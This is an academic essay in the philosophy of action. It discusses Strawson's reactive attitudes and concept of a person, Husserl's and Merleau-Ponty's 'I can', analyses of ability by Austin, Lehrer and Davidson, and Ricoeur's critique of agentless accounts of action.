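Strawson concluded that the concept of a person is primitive, meaning that we don't form it by combining the idea of a mind with the idea of a body. A person is a single kind of thing to which two kinds of predicate apply. "M-predicates", such as "weighs ten stone" and "is in the drawing-room", also apply to material bodies that we would never think of as conscious. "P-predicates" are all the others we apply to persons, such as "is smiling", "is in pain" and "believes in God". Brito García (2017) describes in *La responsabilidad en Paul Ricoeur* how Ricoeur adopted this idea of persons as basic things. Ricoeur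 later complained that it treats a person as someone we talk about and not as someone who can say "I".

### Coiling a rope

I can apply most P-predicates, such as "is depressed", to myself without observing myself, but other people have to go by how I behave. Strawson thought that behaviour has to be a "logically adequate" criterion for such predicates, and not just a sign of what I feel, because if it were merely a sign, nobody could have learned what it was a sign of.

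He gave a special place to predicates like "is coiling a rope" and "is writing a letter" because the temptation is very weak in their case. Coiling a rope involves a fairly definite pattern of movement but no particular feeling. Someone who is coiling a rope normally knows this without watching her hands, like Anscombe's man at the pump, whereas I find it out by looking. Yet hardly anyone would say that she knows about one thing and I know about another. So these examples show how we can apply the same predicate on two different bases. They also show that we can know without observation what our bodies are doing, as well as our private experiences.

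Strawson also thought that we see people coiling ropes and writing letters, rather than seeing their hands move and then guessing at an intention behind the movement. We understand these movements as actions because we act in similar ways ourselves. On this view, Davidson and the agent causalists are wrong to begin with a bodily movement and ask what must be added to make it an action. For Strawson, we begin with the idea of a person coiling a rope, and get the idea of a mere movement by leaving something out.

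Strawson's argument is about our concepts, and Davidson could accept most of it, because it may still leave something to explain. People recognised gold long before anybody knew what made it gold. Similarly, we may have to understand what a person is before we can understand minds, movements and intentions, and it could still turn out that whenever a person coils a rope, her intention causes her hands to move.

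### Ayer's child

In "The Concept of a Person" (1963), A. J. Ayer objected to the claim that behaviour is a logically adequate criterion for ascribing states of consciousness to others. He imagined a child raised without human company by lifelike automata, which teach him to speak. The child learns to apply words for thoughts and feelings both to himself and to the automata. He is often right about himself, but always wrong when he ascribes thoughts or feelings to them, because they aren't conscious. If so, it seems he can ascribe states of consciousness to himself even though his criteria for ascribing them to others never work.

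One reply is that the child does what step 1 requires. He has the idea of others who feel pain and knows when to say that they do, and Strawson never said that the child had to be right. But the example does create a problem if "logically adequate" means that behaviour guarantees the state of mind. Actors who pretend to be in pain would also show that behaviour doesn't guarantee this.

Strawson could use Hart's idea of defeasibility here. When somebody writhes and groans, we are entitled to say that she is in pain, unless she is pretending, or is an automaton, or something else defeats the claim. A criterion can be part of what we learn when we learn the word "pain" and still sometimes be misleading. Defeasibility seems to fit this case better than it fitted Smith and his hammer. But if Strawson replies this way, his argument shows only that I must have the idea of other persons, not that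 there are any.

### Resentment and ill will

The worry that mattered most to Kant and Chisholm was that if earlier causes fix everything we do, we can't deserve blame for any of it. Neither Hart's essay nor *Individuals* deals with this worry, but Strawson (1962) addressed it directly in *Freedom and Resentment*. He called people who have this worry "pessimists". Their opponents, the "optimists", think that our moral practices would be fine even if determinism were true, usually because blame and punishment are useful ways of influencing what people do.

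Strawson thought the optimists had left something out, because when we blame a person we aren't just trying to improve her behaviour. But he rejected what the pessimists wanted to add, which he called "the obscure and panicky metaphysics of libertarianism". Agent causation would presumably count as part of this. He thought both sides had paid too little attention to how people feel about one another.

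If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt for you, but you probably won't resent it in the same way. Strawson called resentment a "reactive attitude", along with gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings and some kinds of love. These are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in what they do.

Hieronymi (2020), in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes a reactive attitude as *x*'s reaction to what *x* takes to be the quality of *y*'s will towards *z*. If the ill will was towards you, so that you are both *x* and *z*, you feel resentment. If it was towards somebody else, you may feel indignation on her behalf. If the ill will was your own, so that you are both *x* and *y*, you may feel guilt or remorse. Frustration and disappointment, by contrast, don't have to be about anybody's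 will. A driver may be frustrated with a car that won't start without thinking that it meant her any harm.

### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson then looked at what makes us give up resentment. Sometimes we learn of an excuse for the act, such as "he didn't mean to", "he didn't know", "someone pushed him" or "they left him no alternative". We still think of the person as someone it would make sense to resent, but on this occasion he didn't show the ill will we thought we saw.

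Resentment can also lessen without disappearing, or give way to gratitude. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, somebody falls into you and pushes you over. If he was rushing to help you, you may end up grateful. If he was barging past to see somebody else, you will probably still resent it a little, because he should have been more careful.

In other cases we learn something about the person, such as that "he wasn't himself", that "he's only a child", or that he has a severe mental illness. These are usually called exemptions, and they make us stop treating him, for now or for good, as someone from whom we can demand ordinary goodwill. The Open University's guide to the paper explains that some exemptions apply only for a time, to a person who is generally responsible, while others apply because of who or how someone is. Exemptions don't imply that the person meant no harm,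 since a small child who bites his sister may mean to hurt her very much.

We then take what Strawson called the "objective attitude" and see the person as somebody to manage, treat, cure or train. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or the kind of love that two adults have for each other. Strawson remarked that you may fight such a person but you can't quarrel with him, and that if you talk to him you can at most pretend to reason with him. In the "participant attitude", by contrast, we are involved with people and liable to resent what they do.

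Strawson noticed that the attitude we take towards someone doesn't depend only on what sort of person they are. We can sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, out of curiosity, as a matter of policy, or because being involved with them has become a strain. But he thought we can't keep this up for very long.

### Why determinism might make no difference

The pessimist thinks that if determinism is true, we ought to take the objective attitude towards everyone all the time. Strawson replied that determinism doesn't provide the right kind of reason for this. It doesn't imply that nobody ever knows what he is doing or that everybody does everything by accident, so it doesn't excuse us all. Nor does it exempt us all, since it doesn't imply that everybody is a child or mentally ill. When we take the objective attitude towards someone who is severely ill, it isn't because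 we have found out that his behaviour has causes and other people's doesn't.

Strawson also thought that giving up the reactive attitudes altogether was practically inconceivable, because we are too deeply committed to ordinary human relationships. If we could somehow choose whether to keep them, he thought, it would be rational to weigh what human life would gain and lose, and the truth of determinism wouldn't settle that.

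Hieronymi thinks many readers are mistaken in taking the claim about what is inconceivable to be the heart of the paper. She also rejects the reading on which Strawson simply ruled out questions about a whole practice on the ground that we would have to ask them in the practice's own terms. Neither reading explains why he twice accuses his opponent of something like a contradiction, once when he remarks that abnormality can't be the universal condition. On her reading, what we expect from one another depends on what people are ordinarily like. We exempt those who fall well outside the ordinary range, and it makes no sense to suppose that everyone does.

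This argument seems too quick, because exemptions may be for people who lack certain abilities, not for people who are unusual. If everyone developed severe dementia tomorrow, dementia would be normal, but it would presumably still exempt people. The example doesn't help the pessimist much, though. Dementia would take away abilities that people used to have, whereas determinism, if it is true, was always true, including of all the people from whom we learned what to expect of an adult. A pessimist who wants to say that those people also lacked something needs an independent argument about what it was, such as Chisholm's argument that they could never have done otherwise.

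### Robert Harris

Gary Watson tested Strawson's theory against the case of a real murderer in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987). In California in 1978, Robert Harris and his brother took a car from two teenage boys to use in a bank robbery. Harris told the boys they wouldn't get hurt. Then he shot them both, and soon afterwards he ate the hamburgers they had left behind. Even the other men on death row despised him, and one told a reporter that they would have a party when he died.

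None of the usual excuses applies to Harris. He knew what he was doing, he meant to do it, and nobody made him. It's hard to imagine a clearer case of ill will, and most people who read about the murders are outraged.

Watson then described Harris's childhood. His mother gave birth to him early, after his father had kicked her in the stomach. His father beat him, and his mother came to blame him for her unhappiness and wouldn't let him near her. One of his sisters remembered him as a sensitive boy who wanted affection. At fourteen he went to a youth prison for stealing a car, and other inmates raped him there. By the time he came home at nineteen, he had begun to enjoy killing animals.

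This changes how most readers feel about him, but it is hard to say why it should. It can't be an excuse, because it explains why he bore the boys so much ill will without showing that he bore them any less. Strawson included misfortune in a person's upbringing among his exemptions but said little about why it belongs there.

One explanation is that Harris had become unable to see why other people's suffering mattered. Watson suggested that blame is a kind of moral demand, which makes sense only if the person we blame could understand it. If so, there was perhaps no point in addressing demands to Harris. But then, strangely, the more thoroughly evil someone becomes, the less we can blame him. Watson also thought the story makes us uneasy about ourselves. We wonder whether we would have become like Harris if we had had his childhood, and it seems mostly luck that we didn't.

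Kant thought that we blame the malicious liar as if his past made no difference. But Harris's past does seem to make a difference, at least to how comfortable we are with blaming him. This lets the pessimist criticize the practice by its own standards. She can point out that we already hesitate to blame someone when we see how his bad character came about, and say that we would hesitate about everyone if we knew enough.

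Strawson has a fairly good answer to this. Somebody with a happy childhood has a causal history too, and hearing about it doesn't make us hesitate. So we are troubled by the damage that causes did to Harris, not by the mere fact that there were causes. The worry about luck is harder to answer, since nobody chooses a childhood that leaves these abilities intact. But that worry doesn't depend on determinism, because Harris would have been no less unlucky if his character had developed partly by chance.

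### Does being entrenched make a practice right?

We might accept that people can't stop resenting one another and still wonder whether they should. Many deeply entrenched practices, such as blood feuds, have been wrong. The brother in Geach's story presumably found it natural to want the death of the man who fell on the bystander, and the rules of his community supported him.

Strawson answered that we can criticise and change a great deal within the practice, for example by deciding that accidents are excuses or that some illness is an exemption. But he denied that the whole framework of reactive attitudes needs a justification from outside. He compared it to induction, our habit of expecting the future to resemble the past in the ways we have learned to rely on. We can get better at induction and correct particular mistakes, but we never chose to start and we couldn't stop.

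The comparison with induction helps only up to a point. We couldn't cross a road without any expectations about the future, but somebody who gave up resentment could still be sad about what people did to her, protect herself from them and care about her friends. She might lose something important, but it isn't obvious that she would lose everything that makes a relationship worth having. So even if we can't do without reactive attitudes as a whole, it doesn't follow that we need the ones that make us want people to suffer.

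McGeer (2014) thinks that Strawson had more to rely on than entrenchment. In his paper she finds three supports for the practice: its naturalness, its place in everyday life, and its consequences. This fits his remark that we would have to look at the gains and losses to human life. But an appeal to consequences makes him sound like the optimists he criticised. If resenting cruelty were good for all of us, that would be a reason to keep the practice, but it wouldn't show that Harris deserved anyone's resentment, which was the pessimist's question.

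Strawson doesn't quite say in the paper that to be responsible is just to be held responsible by others, though people also often attribute this view to him. If it were true, a whole community couldn't blame the wrong people. Alvarez, in *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and ‘The Problem of Blame’*, warns more generally that some of the ideas Strawson's paper has inspired distort it.

### What Strawson leaves unexplained

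"Someone pushed him" is an excuse because it means treading on your hand wasn't something he did. So when we use it, we already distinguish what a person does from what merely happens to him, but Strawson doesn't say what this distinction consists in. His theory also needs something like Davidson's "because". Charles's family, for example, might feel something other than plain resentment if the poisoner acted out of mercy, but not if he acted on his other motive. Strawson says we react to the will a person shows in an action, but he doesn't explain what makes an action show one motive rather than the other.

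Strawson might not need a theory of action. He wanted to know whether determinism gives us a reason to stop resenting people, and for this it is enough that we can tell excuses from non-excuses and that determinism doesn't abolish the difference. Judges recognised duress long before there were any theories of action. His view of persons also gives him a reason not to look for a theory that builds actions out of movements and their causes, since he thinks we understand people doing things like coiling ropes before we understand the movements or their causes.

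This is a good defence of our continuing to blame people, but it doesn't explain what it is for an action to begin with someone. Steward's bird and Frankfurt's spider move themselves, and nobody resents either. So the reactive attitudes can't be what makes a movement something a creature does. And if Chisholm is right that a person deserves blame only if she could have refrained, then Strawson can't set aside the question of origin even when he is writing about blame. He has to explain what "she could have refrained" means, or show that our practice doesn't depend on it.

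## The "I can" and the analysis of ability

If a person could have refrained from doing what she did, she had an ability that she didn't use. Unused abilities are puzzling because we can watch what people do but not what they could have done. Husserl and Merleau-Ponty approached abilities through the agent's sense of having them, whereas J. L. Austin, Keith Lehrer and Davidson asked what we mean by the word "can".

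### Husserl and the stiff hand

Husserl (1952), in *Ideen zu einer reinen Phänomenologie und phänomenologischen Philosophie*, says that a person's own body appears to her from outside as a material thing with causes and effects like any other, and from inside as an organ she moves freely and through which she experiences everything else. This volume, usually called *Ideas II*, came out fourteen years after his death. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*, his assistant Edith Stein had tried to recast it to fit her own philosophy, which may explain some of its gaps.

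In section 38 Husserl calls the body the organ of the will. A pianist can move her hand directly, but she can move a key only by moving her hand. This resembles Davidson's claim that we do everything else by moving our bodies. But Davidson was sorting events into actions and mere happenings, while Husserl was describing how a movement seems to the person who makes it. Our ability to move also affects what we see. From the street we see only the front of a house, but it looks like something with a back, partly because we could walk round it. In *Husserl's Phenomenology*, Zahavi takes the main point to be that only a subject with a moving body could perceive things this way.

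In Section 60, Husserl separates what a person can do from what she can merely conceive. The pianist can imagine, without contradiction, a piano that plays whenever she frowns at it, but playing like that isn't open to her. Husserl calls what is open to her a "practical possibility", and he thinks she can decide only between practical possibilities. She might wish that frowning worked, but she can't seriously decide to play by frowning. Imagining isn't enough to tell her what she can do, because she can just as easily imagine a scale played twice as fast as her fingers will go.

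In section 59, Husserl connects a person's sense of what she can do with what she has done before. One of his examples is playing the piano, which we can extend. Suppose she learned a piece as a student. At first she couldn't reach the wide chords in the left hand, then she could reach them with an effort, and after some months she stopped noticing them. Years later she sits down to play the piece again. The opening chord seems within reach before she touches a key, and she doesn't infer this from her past performances. But when she starts, her hand is stiff and her fourth finger drags, so she slows down and presses harder. The passage may come back after a few attempts, or she may have to admit that she can't play it any more.

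Resistance therefore comes in degrees, and she learns what she can do partly by finding out how much of it gives way. Husserl mentions people who are out of practice, and people who have to learn to walk again after a long time in bed, though it comes back quickly. An inflamed tendon may explain the pianist's stiffness, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the experience of no longer being able to do something is different from a causal explanation of it. A passage she used to play as a whole has become a row of separate notes, and she could know this without knowing anything about tendons.

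Husserl thinks that a person's character also limits what she can do. She might be able to imagine in every detail stealing from a friend and still find that she couldn't do it. But he counts her as free when she decides from herself, without passively giving in to other people or letting her inclinations drag her along. In one of his examples, a thirsty man reaches for a cup, notices a poor, hungry child who is also thirsty, and gives the child the cup. People who knew the man might have expected this, but it still came from him, and Husserl says that it shows his good heart. This kind of freedom is much weaker than spontaneity in Kant's sense, since the man could have it even if something earlier determined what he did.

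### Merleau-Ponty and Schneider

Merleau-Ponty had read Husserl's manuscript before he published *Phenomenology of Perception* in 1945. In that book he claims that consciousness is first of all an "I can" and not an "I think that". He thought that when somebody reaches for a cup, the reaching is already a way of being directed at the cup, and he called this "motor intentionality". He was rejecting the natural view that she first represents where the cup is and how her arm should move, and that her body then carries this out. He didn't deny that people sometimes think before they move, but he held that such thinking depends on a more basic familiarity with things.

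Merleau-Ponty gives the example of an organist who has to give a recital on an instrument he has never played, with a different number of keyboards and the stops in different places, and who needs only about an hour's practice. Merleau-Ponty argued that an hour is too short to form a new reflex for every stop, and that the organist doesn't memorise a plan of the stops either. The organist gets used to the instrument through his hands and feet, much as people get used to a new house.

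An obvious reply is that the organist's brain has built a plan he isn't aware of. Merleau-Ponty could accept this and say that the plan belongs in the physiologist's theory but isn't something the organist himself has in mind. Merleau-Ponty's claim would then be about the person, which makes it less radical than it first sounds and compatible with a theory on which the brain represents a great deal.

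Merleau-Ponty's main evidence came from a patient named Johann Schneider, a German soldier who was 23 when fragments of a mine hit the back of his head in June 1915. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein and the psychologist Adhémar Gelb examined him in Frankfurt and wrote about him for years. As Merleau-Ponty tells it, Schneider could take out his handkerchief and blow his nose, and he earned a living by making wallets at about three-quarters of the normal rate. If a mosquito bit him, his hand went straight to the place. He could also take hold of his nose when asked. But he couldn't point to it unless he was allowed to grasp it, and he couldn't do the task if he had to stop his hand just short of his nose or touch it with a ruler.

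Schneider had similar trouble with movements that had no practical purpose. If someone asked him to draw a circle in the air, he first had to find his arm by moving his whole body. Then he made various rough movements until one happened to be curved, and he quickly completed the circle.

Schneider could grasp his nose but couldn't point to it. Merleau-Ponty argued that this can't have been paralysis, since the two actions use nearly the same movement. Schneider must also have known in some way where his nose was, or he couldn't have grasped it. If grasping depended on a prior representation of the nose's position, it is hard to see why he couldn't use the same representation to point. So there must be a way of knowing where one's nose is that consists in being able to reach it.

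This argument shows at most that Schneider couldn't use one representation for both tasks. He may have had one that guided his grasping but lacked another that he needed for pointing. Since the 1990s, David Milner and Melvyn Goodale have defended a theory of this kind for vision. Their patient D.F. could post a card through a slanted slot, although she couldn't say which way the slot was slanted or turn the card to match it from a distance. They concluded that the brain processes what we see separately for guiding movement and for recognising things. Their work makes the gap between Schneider's grasping and his pointing easier to believe, but they explain such gaps by two kinds of processing rather than by the absence of representation.

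Jensen (2009), in *Motor intentionality and the case of Schneider*, finds a more basic problem. Merleau-Ponty uses the case in two incompatible ways. When Schneider grasps his nose, he is supposed to show motor intentionality in a pure form, because it has survived his injury. But when Schneider searches for a circle, Merleau-Ponty says he lacks something between movement and thought, and calls this motor intentionality as well. Schneider can't both exemplify an ability and have lost it. Jensen recommends keeping the idea that Schneider had lost it, which he thinks also fits the original reports better.

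If Jensen is right, the case suggests a different conclusion about the "I can", that fluent bodily skill can survive in someone who has lost much of the sense that he begins what he does. Schneider moved well when his situation called for a movement. He had trouble with movements that were merely possible, like drawing a circle because someone suggested it, though healthy people can make thousands of these without any need to. Merleau-Ponty also quotes him as saying that his movements seemed to result from the situation, and that he was hardly aware of any initiative of his own.

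We should be careful about building much on one patient, especially this one. Marotta and Behrmann (2004), in *Patient Schn*, report doubts about whether the original investigations were valid, and suggest that Schneider's condition may need a different classification. Richard Jung and Eberhard Bay examined him in the 1940s and couldn't confirm the earlier findings. Georg Goldenberg has since argued that the reports are incoherent and that Schneider may have produced some of his odd behaviour to satisfy the scientists. Jensen isn't convinced and, following Martha Farah, points out that Schneider could have recovered by the 1940s, as at least one similar patient did. Later patients also began, without prompting, to trace the outlines of things they couldn't recognise by sight, which was one of Schneider's most suspicious habits. These are good reasons not to dismiss the case, but they support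 the reports of his tracing better than the reports of his failure to point.

### Throwing like a girl

In "Throwing Like a Girl" (1980), Iris Marion Young objected that not everyone has the confident, capable body Merleau-Ponty describes. She started from the phenomenologist Erwin Straus's observation that little boys put their whole bodies into throwing a ball, whereas girls tend to use only the arm. Straus attributed this to a mysterious feminine attitude. Young thought it had more to do with how girls grow up. They get less practice at such activities, people warn them about getting hurt, and they learn to think of their bodies as objects that others look at.

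Young called the result "inhibited intentionality". A woman facing a heavy box may see that it can be lifted, and in that sense she has an "I can". But she sees lifting it as something that *someone* could do, while she already feels an "I cannot" in her own body, so she doesn't use her full strength. The box stays on the floor, which seems to confirm that she was right. Young thought women often underuse their real strength and skill in this way.

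Young relied on description and her own experience, not on measurements, and it isn't easy to separate inhibition from lack of practice. She also restricted her claim to women in contemporary industrial, urban and commercial society, according to a quotation in the Diversity Reading List, an online guide to philosophy by authors from under-represented groups. But even if her account is true of only some people, it shows that the lived sense of ability can create the limit it seems to reflect. The pianist found out that she was wrong to think she could play, but the woman with the box may never find out that she can lift it, because she thinks she can't.

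### Austin's putt

We need some idea of what an ability is before we can say that either of them is mistaken. A natural suggestion, which Chisholm rejected, is that a person can do something provided she would do it if she chose to. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace this "conditional analysis" from David Hume in 1748 to G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer. It appealed to people who wanted to reconcile free will with determinism, and it explains why your doubt that a pianist can play a piece usually matches your doubt that she would play it if she tried.

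In "Ifs and Cans" (1956), Austin attacked Moore's version by pointing out that the "if" in "I can if I choose" is peculiar. "I pant if I run" implies that if I am not panting, I am not running. But "I can if I choose" doesn't imply that if I can't, I don't choose to. It implies that I can, whether or not I choose to. Similarly, "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them" implies that the biscuits are there whether or not you want them.

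This point about English doesn't refute the idea that abilities are conditional, because we could state the analysis without the phrase "I can if I choose". Austin's footnote about a golfer is more damaging. The golfer misses a very short putt and kicks himself, because he could have holed it. He doesn't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try. Nor does he mean that he would have holed it if the conditions had been different, since he is talking about the conditions exactly as they were. If he then holes the same putt again and again, this will tend to confirm what he said.

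One could object that something must have made him miss, perhaps a twitch in his wrist, so he couldn't have holed it that time. Austin replied that the belief that everything has an explanation isn't part of the ordinary meaning of "can". He thought human abilities are simply liable to fail now and then.

Whether someone could have done something depends on which facts we hold fixed. David Lewis remarked in 1976 that he could speak Finnish, in that he had the vocal equipment for it and an ape did not, but that nobody should take him to Finland as an interpreter. Similarly, if we hold fixed the green, the weather and the golfer's skill, but not the twitch, he could have holed the putt. If we hold fixed everything before the ball left the club, he could have holed it only if determinism is false. The weaker reading seems enough to entitle the golfer to kick himself, but Chisholm's argument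 about responsibility requires the stronger one. Austin's phrase "conditions exactly as they were" makes the two easy to confuse.

The missed putt refutes the conditional analysis's claim that someone who can do something always does it when she tries. We might repair the analysis by comparing abilities with dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fragile thing is roughly one that is disposed to break when struck. Just as a fragile glass may survive a particular blow, a golfer who is disposed to hole short putts may miss this one. But Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this approach inherits some of the conditional analysis's other problems.

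### The red sweets

The best known of those problems comes from Lehrer's "Cans without Ifs" (1968). He imagined being offered a bowl of small, round, red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and can't bring himself to choose one. The following claims then seem to be consistent:

1. If he chose to take a sweet, he would take one.
2. If he doesn't choose to take one, he is unable to take one.
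3. He doesn't choose to take one.

It follows from 2 and 3 that he can't take a sweet. Since 1 could be true at the same time, 1 can't be what "he can take a sweet" means. Chisholm had made the same complaint four years earlier, but Lehrer's example makes it vivid. Nothing is wrong with the man's arm, and the conditional analysis covers only what would follow from a choice, not whether he could make it.

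We could add that he must also be able to choose, but then we need to say what that ability is. If it means that he would choose to take a sweet if he chose to make that choice, we can ask whether he is able to choose to make it, and so on.

Davidson tried to stop this regress in "Freedom to Act" (1973). He thought the "if" clause should mention the agent's desires and beliefs, which she has but doesn't perform. If it mentioned anything she does, including choosing and trying, we could always ask whether she is able to do that. On his version, roughly, someone can do a thing intentionally if she would do it, given attitudes and beliefs that rationalise doing it.

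This handles one version of Lehrer's case quite well. Suppose the man would love something sweet and knows that the sweets are delicious, but still can't touch one. He has reasons to take one but doesn't, so it looks as though he can't, which is the right answer. But Davidson can't say that anyone who has a reason to do something but doesn't do it is unable to do it. The pianist may want to practise but go to bed because her desire to sleep is stronger. So he has to mean reasons that are strong enough, or that have led to an all-out judgement in favour of acting.

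Lehrer's problem then seems to return. If the aversion prevents the man from ever judging that he should take a sweet, it may still be true that he would take one if he did judge this. Someone in a coma can't raise her arm either, although she presumably would if she had reasons that led her to judge that she should, because she would then be awake. Davidson's change stops us from asking whether the person can perform the condition, but we can still ask whether it is possible for her to be in it.

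Davidson himself gave up hope of a full analysis for a different reason, the problem of saying how reasons must cause an action "in the right way". This helps agent causalists less than they might hope. A glass can be fragile even if nobody can fully define fragility, and the failure of an analysis doesn't show that the power to act belongs to an agent rather than to events in her.

Husserl's distinction gives the right answer about the sweets. The man can conceive of taking one, but taking one isn't a practical possibility for him. The distinction doesn't give us an analysis of ability, though, since we would explain a practical possibility as something he can do.

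### Whether the "I can" is evidence

The best reason to treat the lived "I can" as evidence of a real power is that people learn it from success and failure. In 1984 the psychologist William Warren showed tall and short men pictures of stairs and asked which ones they could climb without using their hands. Both groups judged that they could climb steps up to about 88 per cent of their leg length, close to the limit predicted by a mechanical model of the leg. If people lacked this sense, or if it were usually wrong, they would have great difficulty crossing a room. The golfer's feeling that he could have holed the putt deserves some weight for the same reason, especially if he has holed hundreds like it.

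A phenomenologist might say that the "I can" describes how a person relates to her own body, so we shouldn't ask what it is evidence of. Wittgenstein's bell-puller could know reliably that his arm will move whenever he decides to pull, and still regard the movement as something that happens to him. He would know the truth of a conditional but lack what the pianist has when the chord lies ready under her hand. This seems to be the strongest argument for taking the phenomenology seriously alongside the analysis of "can", and it probably attracted Ricoeur, who later extended the "I can" to speaking, telling one's story and taking responsibility. But the "I can" is more than a description, because when the pianist's hand turns out to be stiff, she discovers that she was wrong about something other than how things had seemed to her.

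Our sense of what we can do can also be wrong in much stranger ways. Merleau-Ponty describes a man who has lost a leg and tries to walk on the phantom one, and who isn't discouraged when he falls. He still feels able to walk on a leg he no longer has. Experiments on the sense of agency raise doubts about related feelings. But we recognise such mistakes by comparing what people feel able to do with what they manage to do, so the mistakes show that the feeling is fallible, but not that it is worthless.

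The feeling looks much weaker as evidence that nothing determined what we did. Spinoza wrote in 1674 that a flying stone, if it were conscious and knew only its own effort to keep moving, would believe that it was free and that it kept moving because it wanted to. The pianist has somewhat better evidence than the stone, which has only ever done one thing. She has played this passage and also stopped halfway through it, so she knows from experience that she can do either. But on each occasion she did only one of them. She can learn from her past that she is able to stop when she wants to, but not that she might have stopped last Tuesday with exactly the same wants, thoughts and brain state, because she has never been in exactly the same state twice.

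## Ricoeur on initiative and the question "who?"

Paul Ricoeur (1913–2005) came to the philosophy of action from phenomenology. He translated Husserl into French and then, around 1970, began to write about Anscombe, Hart, Strawson and Davidson, whom few of his French colleagues took seriously. He brought them together with the "I can" in *Oneself as Another* (1990), which grew out of lectures he gave in Edinburgh in 1986. In *Paul Ricoeur's Hermeneutics of the Self*, Brennan (2015) writes that the organisers had asked Ricoeur to sum up his work, which he found awkward because he thought each of his books took up a question left over from the one before. He then saw that his old questions fell into four groups: who speaks, who acts, who tells the story, and who takes responsibility. The question left over this time was what we want to know when we ask "Who?"

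Suppose the members of a choir receive an anonymous letter accusing their conductor of theft, which the treasurer wrote out of envy. Philosophers of action have said a great deal about what people do and why. Ricoeur noticed that answering one of these questions tends to answer part of the other, as it does with Anscombe's man at the pump. If we ask why the treasurer was writing and learn that she was trying to get the conductor dismissed, we also learn more about what she was doing. If we then treat what she did as an event and her reason as its cause, we can say a lot about the action without saying anything about her. Ricoeur therefore called his third study, which deals with Anscombe and Davidson, an "agentless" semantics of action.

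Ricoeur accepts that naming the treasurer is enough to answer "who?" for ordinary purposes. But the name only tells us which person to look at, and he wants to know how she has to be related to the letter for her name to be the right answer. Davidson asked for something close to this in "Agency" and later admitted he hadn't found it.

### The complaints against Davidson

Ricoeur thinks Davidson began with the wrong expression. In 1963 Davidson was interested in sentences like "she wrote the letter intentionally", where the adverb describes a completed act. Ricoeur considers "she intends to write a letter" more basic, because it concerns an act that hasn't happened yet and may never happen. If the treasurer had fallen ill the night before, she would still have intended to write, but there would have been no act for the adverb to describe. He suspected that philosophers preferred the adverb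 because anybody can inspect a completed act, whereas we mostly have to take a person's word for what she intends to do. Petit (2014), in *Ricœur et la théorie de l’action*, finds a similar thought in Ricoeur's lectures of 1974–75, that if we keep asking "Why?" we eventually reach an intention that has to be the agent's own aiming at a goal and can't be a manner in which the act was done.

Ricoeur made the same complaint about Anscombe, though it fits her less well, since she begins her book with statements of intention about the future. Davidson had already raised it against himself in a 1978 essay, using the example of a squirrel house that nobody builds. Ricoeur knew the essay but thought Davidson had drawn too little from it. If an intention is an all-out judgement that a certain kind of action is desirable, it seems to leave out the treasurer's thought that she herself is going to act.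 She might judge it desirable for somebody to write the letter and hope that the secretary will.

Davidson can put the missing thought into the judgement by saying that it is about her own writing of the letter. He had accepted Castañeda's point that a sentence about intention needs something like "he himself". This makes his analysis of "intentionally", which mentions the agent twice, look surprisingly like one that Ricoeur gave early in his career. Descombes (2014) recalls in *Réponse à Jean-Luc Petit* that Ricoeur took the example of a person who wants to travel and compared what she wants with a Latin infinitive clause, "me to go travelling". Ricoeur explained in 1951 that I appear twice in my own project, as the one who will act and as the one who can.

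A better version of the complaint is that intending settles something that judging doesn't. Suppose the treasurer could send the letter on Monday or Tuesday and thinks neither day is better. She can still make up her mind to send it on Monday. Michael Bratman raised this kind of problem for Davidson in 1985. But he concluded that an intention is a separate state of mind that helps us plan, and someone who thinks reasons and intentions cause actions can accept that. So Ricoeur seems right that Davidson's account of intending was incomplete, but this doesn't show that every causal account must be incomplete.

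Ricoeur also objects to classing actions as events. He thinks that if actions are the same kind of thing as avalanches and short circuits, the agent disappears behind something impersonal. Taken literally, this is false of Davidson's formula for action sentences, which gives the agent a place separate from the event's. The formula doesn't explain what makes someone an agent, but Davidson never claimed that it did.

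Engel (2014), in *Y a-t-il eu vraiment une rencontre entre Ricœur et la philosophie analytique?*, thinks that Ricoeur confuses Davidson's theory of sentences, on which verbs of action refer to events, with his theory of people, on which their intentions cause what they do. Engel accepts that these events are neutral, but denies it follows that people are spectators of their own actions. He adds that Davidson must have cared how agents are related to their actions, because he worried about the climber whose nerves make him let go of the rope and about people who act against their better judgement. Engel concludes that Ricoeur begs the question, though he concedes that Davidson gives no role to the experience of willing or to the agent's body as she lives it.

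Engel is right about the confusion. But Davidson could care about the relation between agents and actions without having explained it, and Engel says that Davidson never solved the climber's case. *Rational agency* also argues that the semantics of action in "Agency" doesn't fit the way we ascribe actions and responsibility, and proposes a semantics that ties an action essentially to agency. A fair version of Ricoeur's charge may therefore be that Davidson wanted to know what makes an event somebody's action, but his theory of events didn't help him find out. We don't know how Davidson would have replied. He and Ricoeur both taught in Chicago, but Engel finds no evidence that they ever met there, and no analytic philosopher contributed to the volume of essays on Ricoeur in the Library of Living Philosophers.

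### Three difficulties in ascribing an act

In his fourth study, Ricoeur turns to ascription, a term he takes from Strawson and Hart. He keeps Strawson's idea that a person is a basic kind of thing, but he thinks ascribing an act to a person is harder to understand than Strawson made it seem.

We can understand a state of mind without thinking of anybody who is in it. A dictionary can define "envy" without saying whose it is, and on Strawson's view the word has to mean the same whether I apply it to myself or to you. Ricoeur thinks we have many such ideas that belong to nobody in particular. An act, however, has to be somebody's own. When we say that the treasurer wrote a letter, we do more than put her name in front of "wrote a letter", because she must be able to recognise the act as hers. Tetaz (2014), in *L’identité narrative comme théorie de la subjectivité pratique*, traces this concern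 to John Locke, who asked when a person can ascribe actions to himself as actions he knows he is the author of. Ricoeur thinks Strawson missed this concern by treating what I say about myself as a special case of what anyone might say about an object.

The contrast between states and acts isn't as sharp as this suggests. We can understand "forging a signature" without thinking of any forger. And a particular pang of envy is as much someone's own as a letter is, since nobody else could have had it. Strawson himself said that we can pick out particular experiences only as the experiences of some person. So what sets an act apart can't be just that it belongs to somebody. We still have to explain how writing the letter, which the treasurer did, differs from her envy, which she underwent.

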